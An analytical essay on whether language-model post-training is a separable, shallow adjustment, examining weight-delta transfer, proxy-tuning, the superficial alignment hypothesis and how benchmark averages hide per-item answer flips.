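# Evidence against post-training as a separable, shallow adjustment to pretrained models

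## The claim that post-training is a separable and shallow adjustment

Post-training is the later part of a language model's training, which turns a system that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have shown that they can express this change as a set of numerical differences, add the differences to a related model, and get much of the assistant's behaviour there without further training. Some researchers conclude that post-training is a thin layer over an unchanged pretrained model, and that developers could remove this layer, describe it with few numbers, and treat it as affecting manner more than ability. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

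### What training changes inside a model

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the basic definition of a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to text. It breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, predicts the next token from the ones before it, and produces a reply by repeating that step.

The model computes the prediction using numbers called weights, or parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that researchers in this area use very often, has about 7.6 billion of them. The weights are arranged in matrices, which are grouped into a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new internal representation of each token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. A last matrix converts the final representation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary,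 and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the representations and logits depend on the prompt.

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them, over terabytes of text, so that the model gives higher probability to whatever token actually comes next. The result is called a base model. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) reports that when a user asks a base model a question, it tends to repeat the question, make up more questions, add background, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

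Post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually has more than one stage. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on curated prompts paired with good replies. Preference optimization trains the model toward the replies that people prefer when they compare several. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a second model that predicts those preferences. To train reasoning, developers have the model attempt problems with checkable answers and raise the probability of the attempts that succeed. These methods normally change the values of the weights but not their number or arrangement, so a researcher can subtract one model's weights from another's.

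### Copying the change into another model

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, write the operation in one line:

$$\theta'_{\text{post}} = \theta'_{\text{base}} + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the weights of a base model, $\theta_{\text{post}}$ those of its post-trained version, and $\theta'_{\text{base}}$ those of another base model, typically a newer release. The part in brackets is the weight delta, computed separately for each weight. If a weight is 0.312 in the base model and 0.309 after post-training, its delta is −0.003, and the matching weight in the new base model goes down by 0.003. "Transfer" here means adding a delta to a different base model with no further training. Cao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, transferred the delta of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the base model of Llama 3.1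 and report that the result reached, on average, about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1's own post-trained version.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of its chat version and added the difference to a Llama 2 model that they had pretrained further on Traditional Chinese text. The resulting model answered in Chinese and refused inappropriate requests in Chinese. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, instead started with a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems and subtracted the weights of a matching model that had only had supervised fine-tuning on the same problems. They treated the difference as the part responsible for reasoning.

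To transfer a weight delta between models, Zbeeb and colleagues ask for identical layer structure and matrix shapes, the same vocabulary, and ideally a common pretrained ancestor. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) is stricter and defines adding, negating and combining deltas only when they all start from the same base model. Moving a delta to a newer base model fits this definition if the new base model is treated as the old one plus a difference $u$. The transferred model is then $\theta_{\text{base}} + u + \Delta\theta$, where $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the old base model, $u$ is the change from more (or different) pretraining, and $\Delta\theta$ is the weight delta from post-training. A successful transfer therefore means that these two changes did not interfere badly with each other.

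Another version leaves the weights unchanged. *RAST* (2025) steers a larger model during generation using the difference in logits between a small reasoning-trained model and its base model. Only the logits need to line up, so the models can differ in size as long as they share a vocabulary.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". "Alignment" here means making a model behave like a helpful assistant, a looser sense than the one common in AI safety, which concerns a system's goals. Zhou and colleagues infer that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should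 be enough to tune a pretrained model.

The hypothesis has three lines of support. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) sorts them by whether the researcher keeps the training data, the trained parameters or the prompt small, and proposes comparing all three by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

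LIMA provides evidence that a few examples suffice for post-training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 chosen prompts and replies, with no reinforcement learning, and human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that the base model needed little instruction, but weaker evidence about how much the 1,000 examples changed it, because a small training set can have large effects.

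*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that few parameters suffice. Training 13 parameters by reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Two details limit how far this result applies to post-training in general. The starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so the 13 parameters account for a last refinement, not the whole step from base model to assistant. And supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the useful signal in reinforcement learning is only the reward, at most one bit for each right-or-wrong attempt, while supervised fine-tuning pushes the model toward every token of a demonstration, including the many that have nothing to do with getting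 the answer right.

Lin and colleagues argue that a good prompt suffices without post-training. They put a system prompt and three fixed, carefully styled examples before the user's question, and base models gave answers that matched or beat those of some post-trained models. They also compared a base and a chat version of Llama 2 token by token. In 77.7% of positions, the chat model's chosen token was also the base model's top choice. The largest differences were mainly on words such as "However", "Thank" or "sorry".

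The base model never had to start an answer itself in this comparison, which people often cite as direct proof that post-training is superficial. At each position, Lin and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's reply up to that point and asked what it would write next. They found the largest shifts in the opening tokens and smaller ones later. Changing one token in twenty can still alter the whole reply, because an opening "sorry" or "cannot" can decide whether the user gets help or a refusal.

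*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the more general criticism that earlier studies show superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree, but don't establish how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who defend a version of the hypothesis, add that Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so critics and defenders could test different things.

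### Four claims

Much of the confusion goes away once four claims stand apart.

Additivity is the claim that adding separate weight changes (deltas) to a model produces roughly the sum of their individual effects. A combined model that gains much less than that sum, or breaks down, would count against it. The evidence for additivity is fairly good, at least among closely related models. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026), a study of distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), found that a delta computed on one post-trained variant of Qwen3-4B also improved other variants, though the delta from the instruction-tuned variant did slightly worse on tasks outside the training distribution.

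A change is separable, or modular, if adding its delta switches on the new behaviour and removing it switches that behaviour off, with the model's other functions unchanged. Wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right count against separability, as do shifts on tasks that the training never targeted. Zbeeb and colleagues claim this property when they describe reasoning as an extractable "modular vector component". Their evidence comes mostly from adding the vector, and one result fits poorly with the claim. Adding it to a small instruction-tuned model raised the GSM8K score by 2.6 points (4.9 with a prompt to think step by step), while subtracting it from the same model lowered the score by 11.8 points. The model had never received that vector, so there was no module to remove. More likely, the subtraction disturbed weights that the model was already using for arithmetic.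 Zbeeb and colleagues note that these were single runs, but the gap is wide.

If post-training is low-dimensional, then training a few numbers, or moving the weights along a few directions, should reproduce most of its effect. Gains that kept shrinking as researchers allowed fewer numbers would count against this. A low-dimensional change can still affect weights throughout the network. Morris and colleagues multiply a small set of trained numbers by fixed random matrices and then by directions taken from the model's own weight matrices, and they apply the product to matrices across the layers.

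The fourth claim is that post-training is shallow, meaning that it changes format, style or the readout (how a model turns its internal representations into an answer) but leaves representations and abilities unchanged. For this to be true, the base and post-trained models would have to have similar representations up to the last step, and the base model would have to be able to do everything the post-trained one can. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related view, that fine-tuning mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, as the "dominant perspective". They found the largest differences between base and fine-tuned representations in the final layers, which fits the shallow claim reasonably well.

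A toy model shows that a change can be low-dimensional, shallow and additive without being separable. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions by computing a score for "yes" relative to "no" and answers yes when the score is above zero. A developer wants it to agree more readily when users ask for help, and post-trains it by adding 1 to the logit for "yes". Suppose it is then asked four factual questions unrelated to helping anyone, which had scores of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 before the change. The probabilities of "yes" rise from 12, 38, 62 and 88 percent to 27, 62, 82 and 95 percent, and the second answer changes from no to yes. The change is low-dimensional because it is a single number, shallow because it leaves intact whatever the model computed about each question, and additive because another shift of 0.5 would bring the total to exactly 1.5. It is not separable because it also affects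 questions unrelated to the behavior the developer wanted to change.

Other combinations are just as easy to construct. If a model's output is $a \times b \times x$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, doubling either $a$ or $b$ adds $x$ to the output, but doubling both adds $3x$. Each change alters only one number, yet their effects do not sum. A model could also store a million new facts and use them only when a prompt begins with a password. That change is separable, but it is neither low-dimensional nor shallow.

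### Why the shallow view appeals

Convenience is a large part of the claim's appeal. Cao and colleagues point out that developers release updated base models almost monthly, making existing post-trained models outdated. Repeating post-training takes labelled data, a reliable reward system and a lot of computing. Huang and colleagues note that repeating RLHF for each language requires new human annotations and several models in memory at once. Adding a delta, the difference in weights between a post-trained model and its base, to another model avoids nearly all of this work.

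The view also offers an explanation for fast progress. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay by Lambert, describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours already in the base model. It gives the example of a small open model whose average evaluation score rose from 35 to 48 through new post-training, with most of pretraining left unchanged. But Lambert also writes that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests, an effect he calls "far from 'superficial'". So one can believe that the raw material comes from pretraining and still think that post-training changes it a great deal.

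The remaining attraction matters more for safety. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* notes that alignment takes extensive resources and that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, easily undo it. The paper looks for what alignment adds in the hope of improving it. If that addition were a detachable part, developers could inspect it, repair it, or remove a piece they did not want. Updating models with little compute requires only additivity and some tolerance for losses. Inspecting or correcting alignment on its own also requires separability, because a developer who edits the delta has to know what else in the model depends on it.

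## Transfer experiments and what their average scores leave out

Transfer experiments are the main evidence that post-training is separable from the underlying model. Researchers usually report the results as benchmark averages, normally the percentage of a fixed set of test questions that a model gets right. A transferred model may score about as well as a model that went through post-training itself, but the averages don't show whether the two get the same questions right, or whether the transferred model now fails questions that its base could answer. A separable change shouldn't cause such failures.

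### The Llama 3 delta on a Llama 3.1 base

In their main experiment, Cao and colleagues moved the delta of Llama 3 Instruct to the Llama 3.1 base, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared the results with Llama 3.1 Instruct, the "native" model post-trained from that base.

The 95% average reported at 70B appears to be a ratio of raw scores. The twelve benchmark scores add up to 910 for the transferred model and 961 for the native one, or 94.8%. The same calculation at 8B gives 90%. A ratio like this includes whatever the base model could already do. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the 70B base model scored 78.5 and the native model 83.4, so the base model had 94% of the native score before the transfer.

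The share of gain recovered leaves out what the base could already do:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{transferred} - \text{base}}{\text{native} - \text{base}}$$

The table shows the 8B scores that Cao and colleagues report and the shares calculated from those scores. The last column shows the corresponding shares for 70B.

| Benchmark and what it tests | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3 Instruct (old) | Transferred | Llama 3.1 Instruct (native) | Share, 8B | Share, 70B |
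|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.0 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 76% | 65% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 36.4 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 75% | 72% |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 32.3 | 66.2 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 102% | 82% |
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | 27.4 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 69.5 | 88% | 96% |
| MBPP EvalPlus (short programs) | 59.3 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 126% | 71% |
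| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 50.0 | 81.4 | 78.5 | 84.2 | 83% | 97% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 11.3 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 49.7 | 46% | 67% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 65.3 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 95% | 93% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 6.3 | 32.8 | 30.6 | 29.7 | 104% | 81% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | – | 60.1 | 60.9 | 67.9 | – | – |
| API Bank (using software tools) | 24.8 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 82.1 | 47% | 91% |
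| MGSM (grade-school maths in several languages) | 4.0 | 60.9 | 60.3 | 68.8 | 87% | 96% |

These are good results for a method that involves no training. Scores rose at both sizes on every benchmark with a base score, and the transferred models recovered on average about 85% of the native models' gain at 8B and 83% at 70B. But the share varied widely between benchmarks. At 8B, the transferred model recovered all of the gain in following instructions and less than half of the gain in competition maths and tool use.

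The old Llama 3 Instruct scores explain most of this. On MATH, the transferred 8B model scored 28.9, close to the old model's 27.6 and far below the native model's 49.7. Across the twelve benchmarks, the transferred model differed from the old Instruct model by 1.9 points on average and from the native one by 7.2. At 70B the gaps were 1.1 and 4.2, and the transferred model scored below the old Instruct model on seven benchmarks and level with it on two, so the newer base contributed very little on these tests.

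The delta reproduced the effect of the old post-training to within a couple of points, even though the base had since changed. This is solid evidence for additivity, but weaker evidence that the delta is a general "assistant" component that brings out whatever ability a base model has. Such a component should have brought out more of the better base's ability. The Llama 3.1 base scored 28.9 on MATH with one post-training recipe and 49.7 with another, so about 21 points depended on the recipe.

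Cao and colleagues reply that some of the shortfall may come from the donor and not from the transfer, because Llama 3.1 Instruct went through more comprehensive post-training than Llama 3 Instruct. The table supports them. The largest gaps at 8B are on MATH and API Bank, where Meta's own post-trained models improved by 22 and 33 points from one release to the next, and the old delta could hardly include gains from the later post-training. This is a good defence of transfer as a method, but it also implies that the content of post-training matters a great deal for some abilities. It does not establish whether the newer post-training taught the model more maths or was better at drawing out maths that it had already learned.

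Cao and colleagues also tested whether scores add as weights do. They predicted each transferred score by adding the old model's gain from post-training to the new base's score. Over more than 500 evaluation metrics at each size, the prediction accounted for over 99% of the variation, with a fitted slope of 0.98. But scores vary so widely between metrics that almost any prediction that keeps easy tests high and hard tests low will fit well. The prediction is less accurate on individual benchmarks. For API Bank at 70B, it is 13.3 + (85.2 − 37.9) = 60.6, but the transferred model scored 82.9. Over the eleven 70B benchmarks that have base scores, the prediction is off by 5.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for a guess that the transferred model will match the old Instruct model.

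The transferred model scores about the same as the old post-trained model, almost regardless of the new base's score. This gives some support to the shallow view, because base scores are often low for reasons that have little to do with ability. The 70B Llama 3.1 base scored 1.3% on GSM8K, while the much weaker 8B base scored 50.0%. The larger model is surely better at arithmetic. Most likely it failed to put its answers in a form that the scoring program could read, or did not stop when it should have. With the delta it scored 92.3%. Much of that gain must come from formatting, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, so recovering 97% of the gain on GSM8K does not mean recovering 97% of a newly acquired skill.

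### Other donors and other bases

If the content of the donor's post-training determines the result, swapping donor and recipient should matter. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tried the swap with the same two Llama releases. Adding either version's delta to the other's base produced a model that followed instructions well, but the older base gained more from the newer delta than the newer base gained from the older delta. This fits the explanation that Cao and colleagues give for their shortfall.

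The choice of donor seems to matter for other kinds of delta too. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, the delta from a Qwen3-4B variant trained for long reasoning matched direct distillation on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, without the small loss that came with the instruction-tuned delta.

Specialised deltas also transfer, with some loss of performance. Cao and colleagues took a medical model that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B and applied its delta to the Llama 3.1 base. The resulting model beat the general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct on all six medical exam subjects tested, but scored 1.4 to 6.4 points below the original medical model on five of them. They then mixed half of the medical delta with half of Llama 3.1's own. The mix scored 82.3 on IFEval, a test of instruction following, which was higher than with either delta alone. On anatomy, however, it lost nearly all of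 the medical model's advantage, scoring 75.6 compared with 88.9 for the medical model and 74.8 for the general-purpose model.

Cao and colleagues also tested more directly whether new knowledge and post-training can be combined. They wrote a fictional biography of a "Dr. Fantasy", briefly pretrained the Llama 3.1 base models on it (125 steps at 8B, 60 at 70B), and then added a post-training delta. The resulting models answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the character correctly, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 Instruct models answered none correctly. This strongly supports the shallow view, since the models learned the facts as base models and could then discuss them as assistants.

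In the same run, the 8B model's average over ten general benchmarks was 2.7 points below the ordinary Instruct model's, but the changes were uneven. MMLU barely moved (69.4 to 69.3) and IFEval rose slightly, while function calling fell from 67.9 to 56.5, HumanEval from 69.5 to 60.4, and multilingual maths from 68.8 to 61.6. Cao and colleagues describe a slight decline on certain benchmarks and attribute it to imperfect transfer, variation in the evaluation setup, or the lack of a final cooling-down stage in their extra pretraining. They can't tell these apart, because no run gave the further-pretrained model its own post-training. Some of the loss could be chance, since HumanEval has only 164 problems and nine points is about fifteen of them.

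*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) applied the same recipe to programming languages too obscure to have much training data. The researchers pretrained base models further on the little code available, then added an instruction delta. Adding the delta raised pass@1, the share of problems that a single sampled answer solves, by 12% on average and by as much as 33% for one model writing Gleam, a small functional language. Because the comparison was with the further-pretrained base, the result shows that the delta helps but not how close the models came to what full post-training would have achieved.

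### Adding and subtracting a reasoning vector

The reasoning vector of Zbeeb and colleagues is narrower than a whole post-training delta, because it covers only what reinforcement learning did differently from supervised fine-tuning. They added it to Qwen2.5 Instruct models at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 55.3% to 58.9%, and to 60.3% when the prompt also asked it to think step by step. HumanEval rose from 76.8% to 79.3%, and to 80.5% with the prompt. SciQ, a set of science questions, fell by 1.5 points with the vector alone but was up 1.7 points with the prompt added.

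Zbeeb and colleagues compared the altered model with that prompt to the untouched model without it, and they do not report results for the untouched model with the prompt. Some of the 4.9-point gain they report for the 1.5B model on GSM8K could therefore come from asking it to think step by step, which also helps many unaltered models. The gains without the prompt are smaller but safer to rely on.

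Zbeeb and colleagues also tried to rule out memorised patterns. They rewrote GSM8K in three ways, using larger numbers and more steps, adding irrelevant digits and typos, or shuffling the sentences. The vector alone still improved the 1.5B model's score by 2.6 to 3.7 points on all three versions. A vector from reinforcement learning on code raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points, which is some sign of a shared component that helps with more than the task it came from. The largest improvement is harder to interpret. On a set of five difficult logic and tracking tasks, the small model rose from 6.7% to 16.9%, while the 7B model rose only from 27.3% to 28.2%. Two of the five tasks offer seven choices, so guessing would score about 14% on them. The small model's low starting score may therefore reflect answers in the wrong form more than an inability to reason.

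The study's subtraction test bears most directly on separability. Zbeeb and colleagues call the 11.8-point loss from subtraction symmetric with the gain from addition, and take the pair as evidence that reasoning is a component developers can add and remove. But the 1.5B model had never received the vector, and the prompts also distort the comparison, because the subtracted model was told to think step by step and the baseline was not. That instruction was worth 2.3 points to the model with the added vector. If it were worth about the same to the untouched model, the true loss from subtraction would be about 14 points, compared with a gain of 2.6 from addition.

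Zbeeb and colleagues report no control in which they subtract a random vector of the same size. If subtraction harmed the model simply by disturbing it, a random vector should do similar harm. They also tested the subtraction only on GSM8K. A similar drop on SciQ or HumanEval would have been informative, because removing a reasoning module should not affect the recall of science facts.

Gains of a few points call for caution because the measured baseline varies between studies. Zbeeb and colleagues measured the 7B Instruct model at 55.3% on GSM8K, while Morris and colleagues, in their study of training 13 parameters, reported 76% for the same model. That difference is about four times the largest gain from the vector. Scoring choices can produce gaps this large. In a small side experiment in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same GSM8K replies with a different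 rule for extracting the final answer, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Transfer through output scores

Before *RAST* steered a large model with a small pair's logit differences, *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) had described the method under the name proxy-tuning. The small tuned model is the "expert" and the same model before tuning is the "anti-expert", and at each step the method adds the difference between their logits to those of the large base model:

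$$s = s_{\text{large base}} + (s_{\text{small tuned}} - s_{\text{small base}})$$

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and only three next tokens matter. The large base model gives "Canberra" a logit of 3.0, "Sydney" 2.0 and "What" 3.5, because a base model often continues a question with another question. The small base model gives them 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. After tuning, the small model gives them 2.0, 2.4 and 0, so it now answers the question, but wrongly. Tuning has changed its logits by +1.0, +0.9 and −3.0. Adding these changes to the large model's logits gives 4.0, 2.9 and 0.5, so the large model now answers "Canberra" with a probability of about 73%, combining the small pair's habit of answering with its own knowledge of the capital.

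*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* points out that the same sum can be rearranged as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small base models, which amounts to giving a small assistant the benefit of more pretraining. The arithmetic fits both descriptions equally well, so the method's success can't by itself establish that post-training is a shallow adjustment to a pretrained model.

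*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removed the need for a shared vocabulary by converting each model's predictions into predictions about the next byte of text. It used a 1-billion-parameter pair from the OLMo 2 family to steer the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned OLMo model. The donor and recipient come from different organisations and have no common ancestor, so transferring a weight delta would have been impossible.

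This is probably the best transfer evidence for the shallow view, since the Llama model's behaviour improved without any change to its representations. But two complete networks compute the correction afresh for every token, rather than applying a fixed list of adjustments such as "make question words less likely". One of those networks has been through post-training, with whatever changes that made to its internals. Developers can apply post-training at the large model's output because a small model computes, in context, what that output should be.

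### Equal scores and different answers

Every comparison so far has used averages, but two models with the same average can disagree on a large share of the questions. The next example is a ten-item test, with R for a right answer and W for a wrong one.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | W | W | W | 4 |
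| Native post-trained model | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | W | W | W | 7 |
| Transferred model | R | R | W | W | R | R | R | R | R | W | 7 |

The transfer recovers (7 − 4) / (7 − 4), or 100%, of the gain. Yet the transferred and native models disagree on four of the ten items (3, 4, 8 and 9). Items 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for separability, because the base and native models both got them right and the transferred model got them wrong. If an evaluation reported only total scores, this transfer would look perfect.

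The term "flips" comes from research on compression, where engineers shrink a model, often by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals and counted the items that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the counts on multiple-choice tests by 20 to 40%. Across seven benchmarks and six compression schemes, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped. On GSM8K, two of the schemes flipped between 12 and 30% of the answers.

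Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancel, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer to a four-option question becomes right only if the model switches to the correct one of the three other options. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and its runner-up. A slight disturbance can swap the two when the gap is small, as it tends to be when the model is wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones, and one form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore change more often, and when they do, the runner-up is often the right one.

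Dutta and colleagues tested whether flips matter to users with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. The original 70B model scored 7.43, and the compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, with larger losses on the second turn. They also read the replies to some of the prompts themselves and found the 4-bit model more likely to ignore an instruction or ramble. They admit that this reading was subjective, and that a flip is only a warning sign, which may or may not lead to visible damage on a given task.

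Singh often found the same effect in public evaluation records. The audit covers 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task, with models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models still disagreed on individual items. The median rate of changed items ("churn") across all 145 was 7.2%. The highest was 34%, on a 198-question test where as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points.

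Singh cautions that the most extreme case comes from a small test, where exact ties happen more easily by chance. Singh also notes that the records cover only models that someone chose to submit or publish, so they are not a random sample of compressed models.

The larger limit here is that both studies are about compression, which adds something like noise to the weights and aims to imitate the original model. A post-training delta is a deliberate change, and many flips from wrong to right are what its makers want. So these studies show what an average can hide, but not that transferred deltas cause regressions. A transferred model could turn out to agree with its native counterpart more closely than a compressed model agrees with its original. That seems unlikely to me by default, though this is only a guess, based on the fact that Cao and colleagues' transferred models differ from the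 native ones by an entire post-training recipe.

### Tests of safety, language and dialogue

The transfer studies include a few tests beyond standard benchmarks, mostly in the chat vector work of Huang and colleagues. To test safety, they drew 200 Chinese prompts from each of seven categories and had another language model judge whether the replies were unsafe. In one comparison, their Traditional Chinese version of Llama 2 gave unsafe replies to 66% of the prompts about insults and 37.5% of those about crime after ordinary fine-tuning on Chinese instructions. With the chat vector added instead of fine-tuning, the rates were 13.5% and 8%. Averaged over the seven categories, the unsafe rate was about 21% with fine-tuning and 6% with the vector.

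This result clearly favors transfer, and the vector came from a model whose safety training was mostly in English. But not every category improved. On physical harm, the unsafe rate was 5.5% with the vector and 1.5% with fine-tuning. The difference is 11 prompts against 3, too few to support much of a conclusion, but a developer would want to read the individual replies in a category like this.

In the same experiments, the chat vector sometimes made models reply in English to questions in Chinese. Chinese-LLaMA replied in Chinese to only 20.9% of the safety prompts, so its very low unsafe rates mostly reflect its behaviour in English. When Huang and colleagues added the vector at half strength, 99.9% of replies were in Chinese, but the unsafe rate on insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5% and the score for general helpfulness fell from 7.07 to 4.61 out of ten.

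Scaling down the vector to fix the language also reduced safety, which is hard to reconcile with a self-contained safety component. This evidence isn't conclusive, because scaling the whole vector is a crude edit and a subtler one might separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues fixed the problem by fine-tuning the model on Chinese instructions before adding the vector at half strength. Those models replied in Chinese and had unsafe rates of 1.5% or less in every category, but the fix required extra training. Cao and colleagues, working with two closely related Llama releases, found that performance barely changed as they varied the strength of the delta between 0.5 and 1.5, so sensitivity to strength probably depends on how far the recipient has moved from the donor's base.

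Huang and colleagues also used TMMLU+, a Traditional Chinese exam benchmark, to check whether the model lost knowledge. The further-pretrained 7B model scored 25.9% without the vector and 26.9% with it, and they conclude that it largely kept its knowledge. But the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored close to that even without the vector, so its score had little room to fall, and the result is weak evidence for or against lost knowledge.

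Evidence on other languages is mixed. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* moved deltas from models fine-tuned on a single language and reports gains over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct of 4.7 points in Malagasy and 15.5 in Turkish on a multilingual version of MMLU. *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) adapted models to Galician, Swahili and Urdu and then added an instruction delta. Scores on a test of whether one sentence follows from another improved in all three languages. Maths scores improved in Swahili and Urdu but fell in Galician, and MMLU scores fell in Urdu and Galician. The researchers found no clear reason, but they suspect problems with how the models split Urdu text into tokens, along with known weaknesses of simple model arithmetic. MGSM is the only multilingual test in Cao and colleagues' main experiment, and results on it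 were reasonably good. The medical experiment also has an MGSM row, but its figures for the three medical models match the GSM8K row exactly, which looks like a copying mistake.

There is almost no evidence about long conversations. Huang and colleagues show one short exchange in which a user asks the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The model with the chat vector remembered it, but a model that had received its chat training before the extra Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning did not. The exchange is useful evidence because the Chinese fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn conversations, but it is only one example.

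All of these tests report averages or single cases. No published study seems to have followed individual questions from a base model to its transferred version and on to the native post-trained model, which is the comparison that the ten-item table describes. It would not be expensive, since researchers who run the benchmarks already have every answer on disk. They would need more questions than most benchmarks contain, however. Singh gives the number needed to establish that two models' accuracies are within a margin $m$ of each other, if they disagree about whether an item is right on a fraction $d$ of items and their true accuracies are equal:

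$$n \approx \frac{6.18\,d}{m^2}$$

If a transferred model and its native counterpart disagreed on 20% of questions, it would take about 3,100 questions to show that their scores were within two points of each other. This assumes the conventional error rates, a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the models equivalent and an 80% chance of correctly doing so. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, and HumanEval, where scores fell nine points in the fictional-biography experiment, has 164.

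## Why weight differences can add up without forming a separate module

The step from "the delta can be added" to "the delta is a module" rests on three premises, which usually go unstated:

1. A delta has about the same effect on a related base model as on the one it came from.
2. A change with a steady effect does its work by itself, without depending on the rest of the model.
3. A change that works by itself leaves the model's other functions alone.

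The Llama experiments support the claim about steady effects reasonably well, at least for average scores, but the inferences drawn from it are flawed. A change that depends on everything around it can still have a steady effect just because it is small. Even a change that has exactly the same effect on every base model can disturb unrelated tasks.

### Small changes add up in almost any smooth function

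Take one output of a model, such as the logit of "yes" on one prompt, and write it as a function $f$ of the weights $\theta$. If $f$ is smooth, calculus gives its value after a small weight change $\delta$ as a Taylor expansion:

$$f(\theta + \delta) = f(\theta) + \delta \cdot \nabla f(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ gives how fast the output changes with each weight, and the matrix $H$ gives how the effect of one weight depends on the values of the others. Two deltas $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ add in the gradient term and interact only through $\delta_1^\top H\,\delta_2$ and smaller higher-order terms. If both deltas shrink to a tenth, their separate effects also shrink to roughly a tenth, but their interaction shrinks to roughly a hundredth. So any smooth function is nearly additive for small enough changes, however entangled its internal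 computation is.

In a model with two weights and the output $w_1 \times w_2$, the weights are strongly entangled, since neither has any effect if the other is zero. The separate effects of changing each weight did not add up when both weights doubled, but they almost do when the changes are small. With weights (1, 1), the output is 1. Adding 0.1 to either weight alone raises the output by 0.1, so the separate effects sum to 0.20. Adding 0.1 to both raises the output to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, a rise of 0.21. An engineer who tested only changes of this size could easily conclude that the two weights were independent parts.

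Adding the same delta to a new base with weights (2, 1) raises the output from 2 to 2.1 × 1.1 = 2.31, a gain of 0.31 compared with 0.21 at the first base. Additivity at one base therefore doesn't guarantee the same effect at another. The extra 0.10 comes from the interaction between the delta and the difference between the two bases, $u^\top H\,\delta$ with $u = (1, 0)$. Transfer works when this term is small or happens to help. On a benchmark, a gain of 0.31 where people expected 0.21 would look like unusually good transfer.

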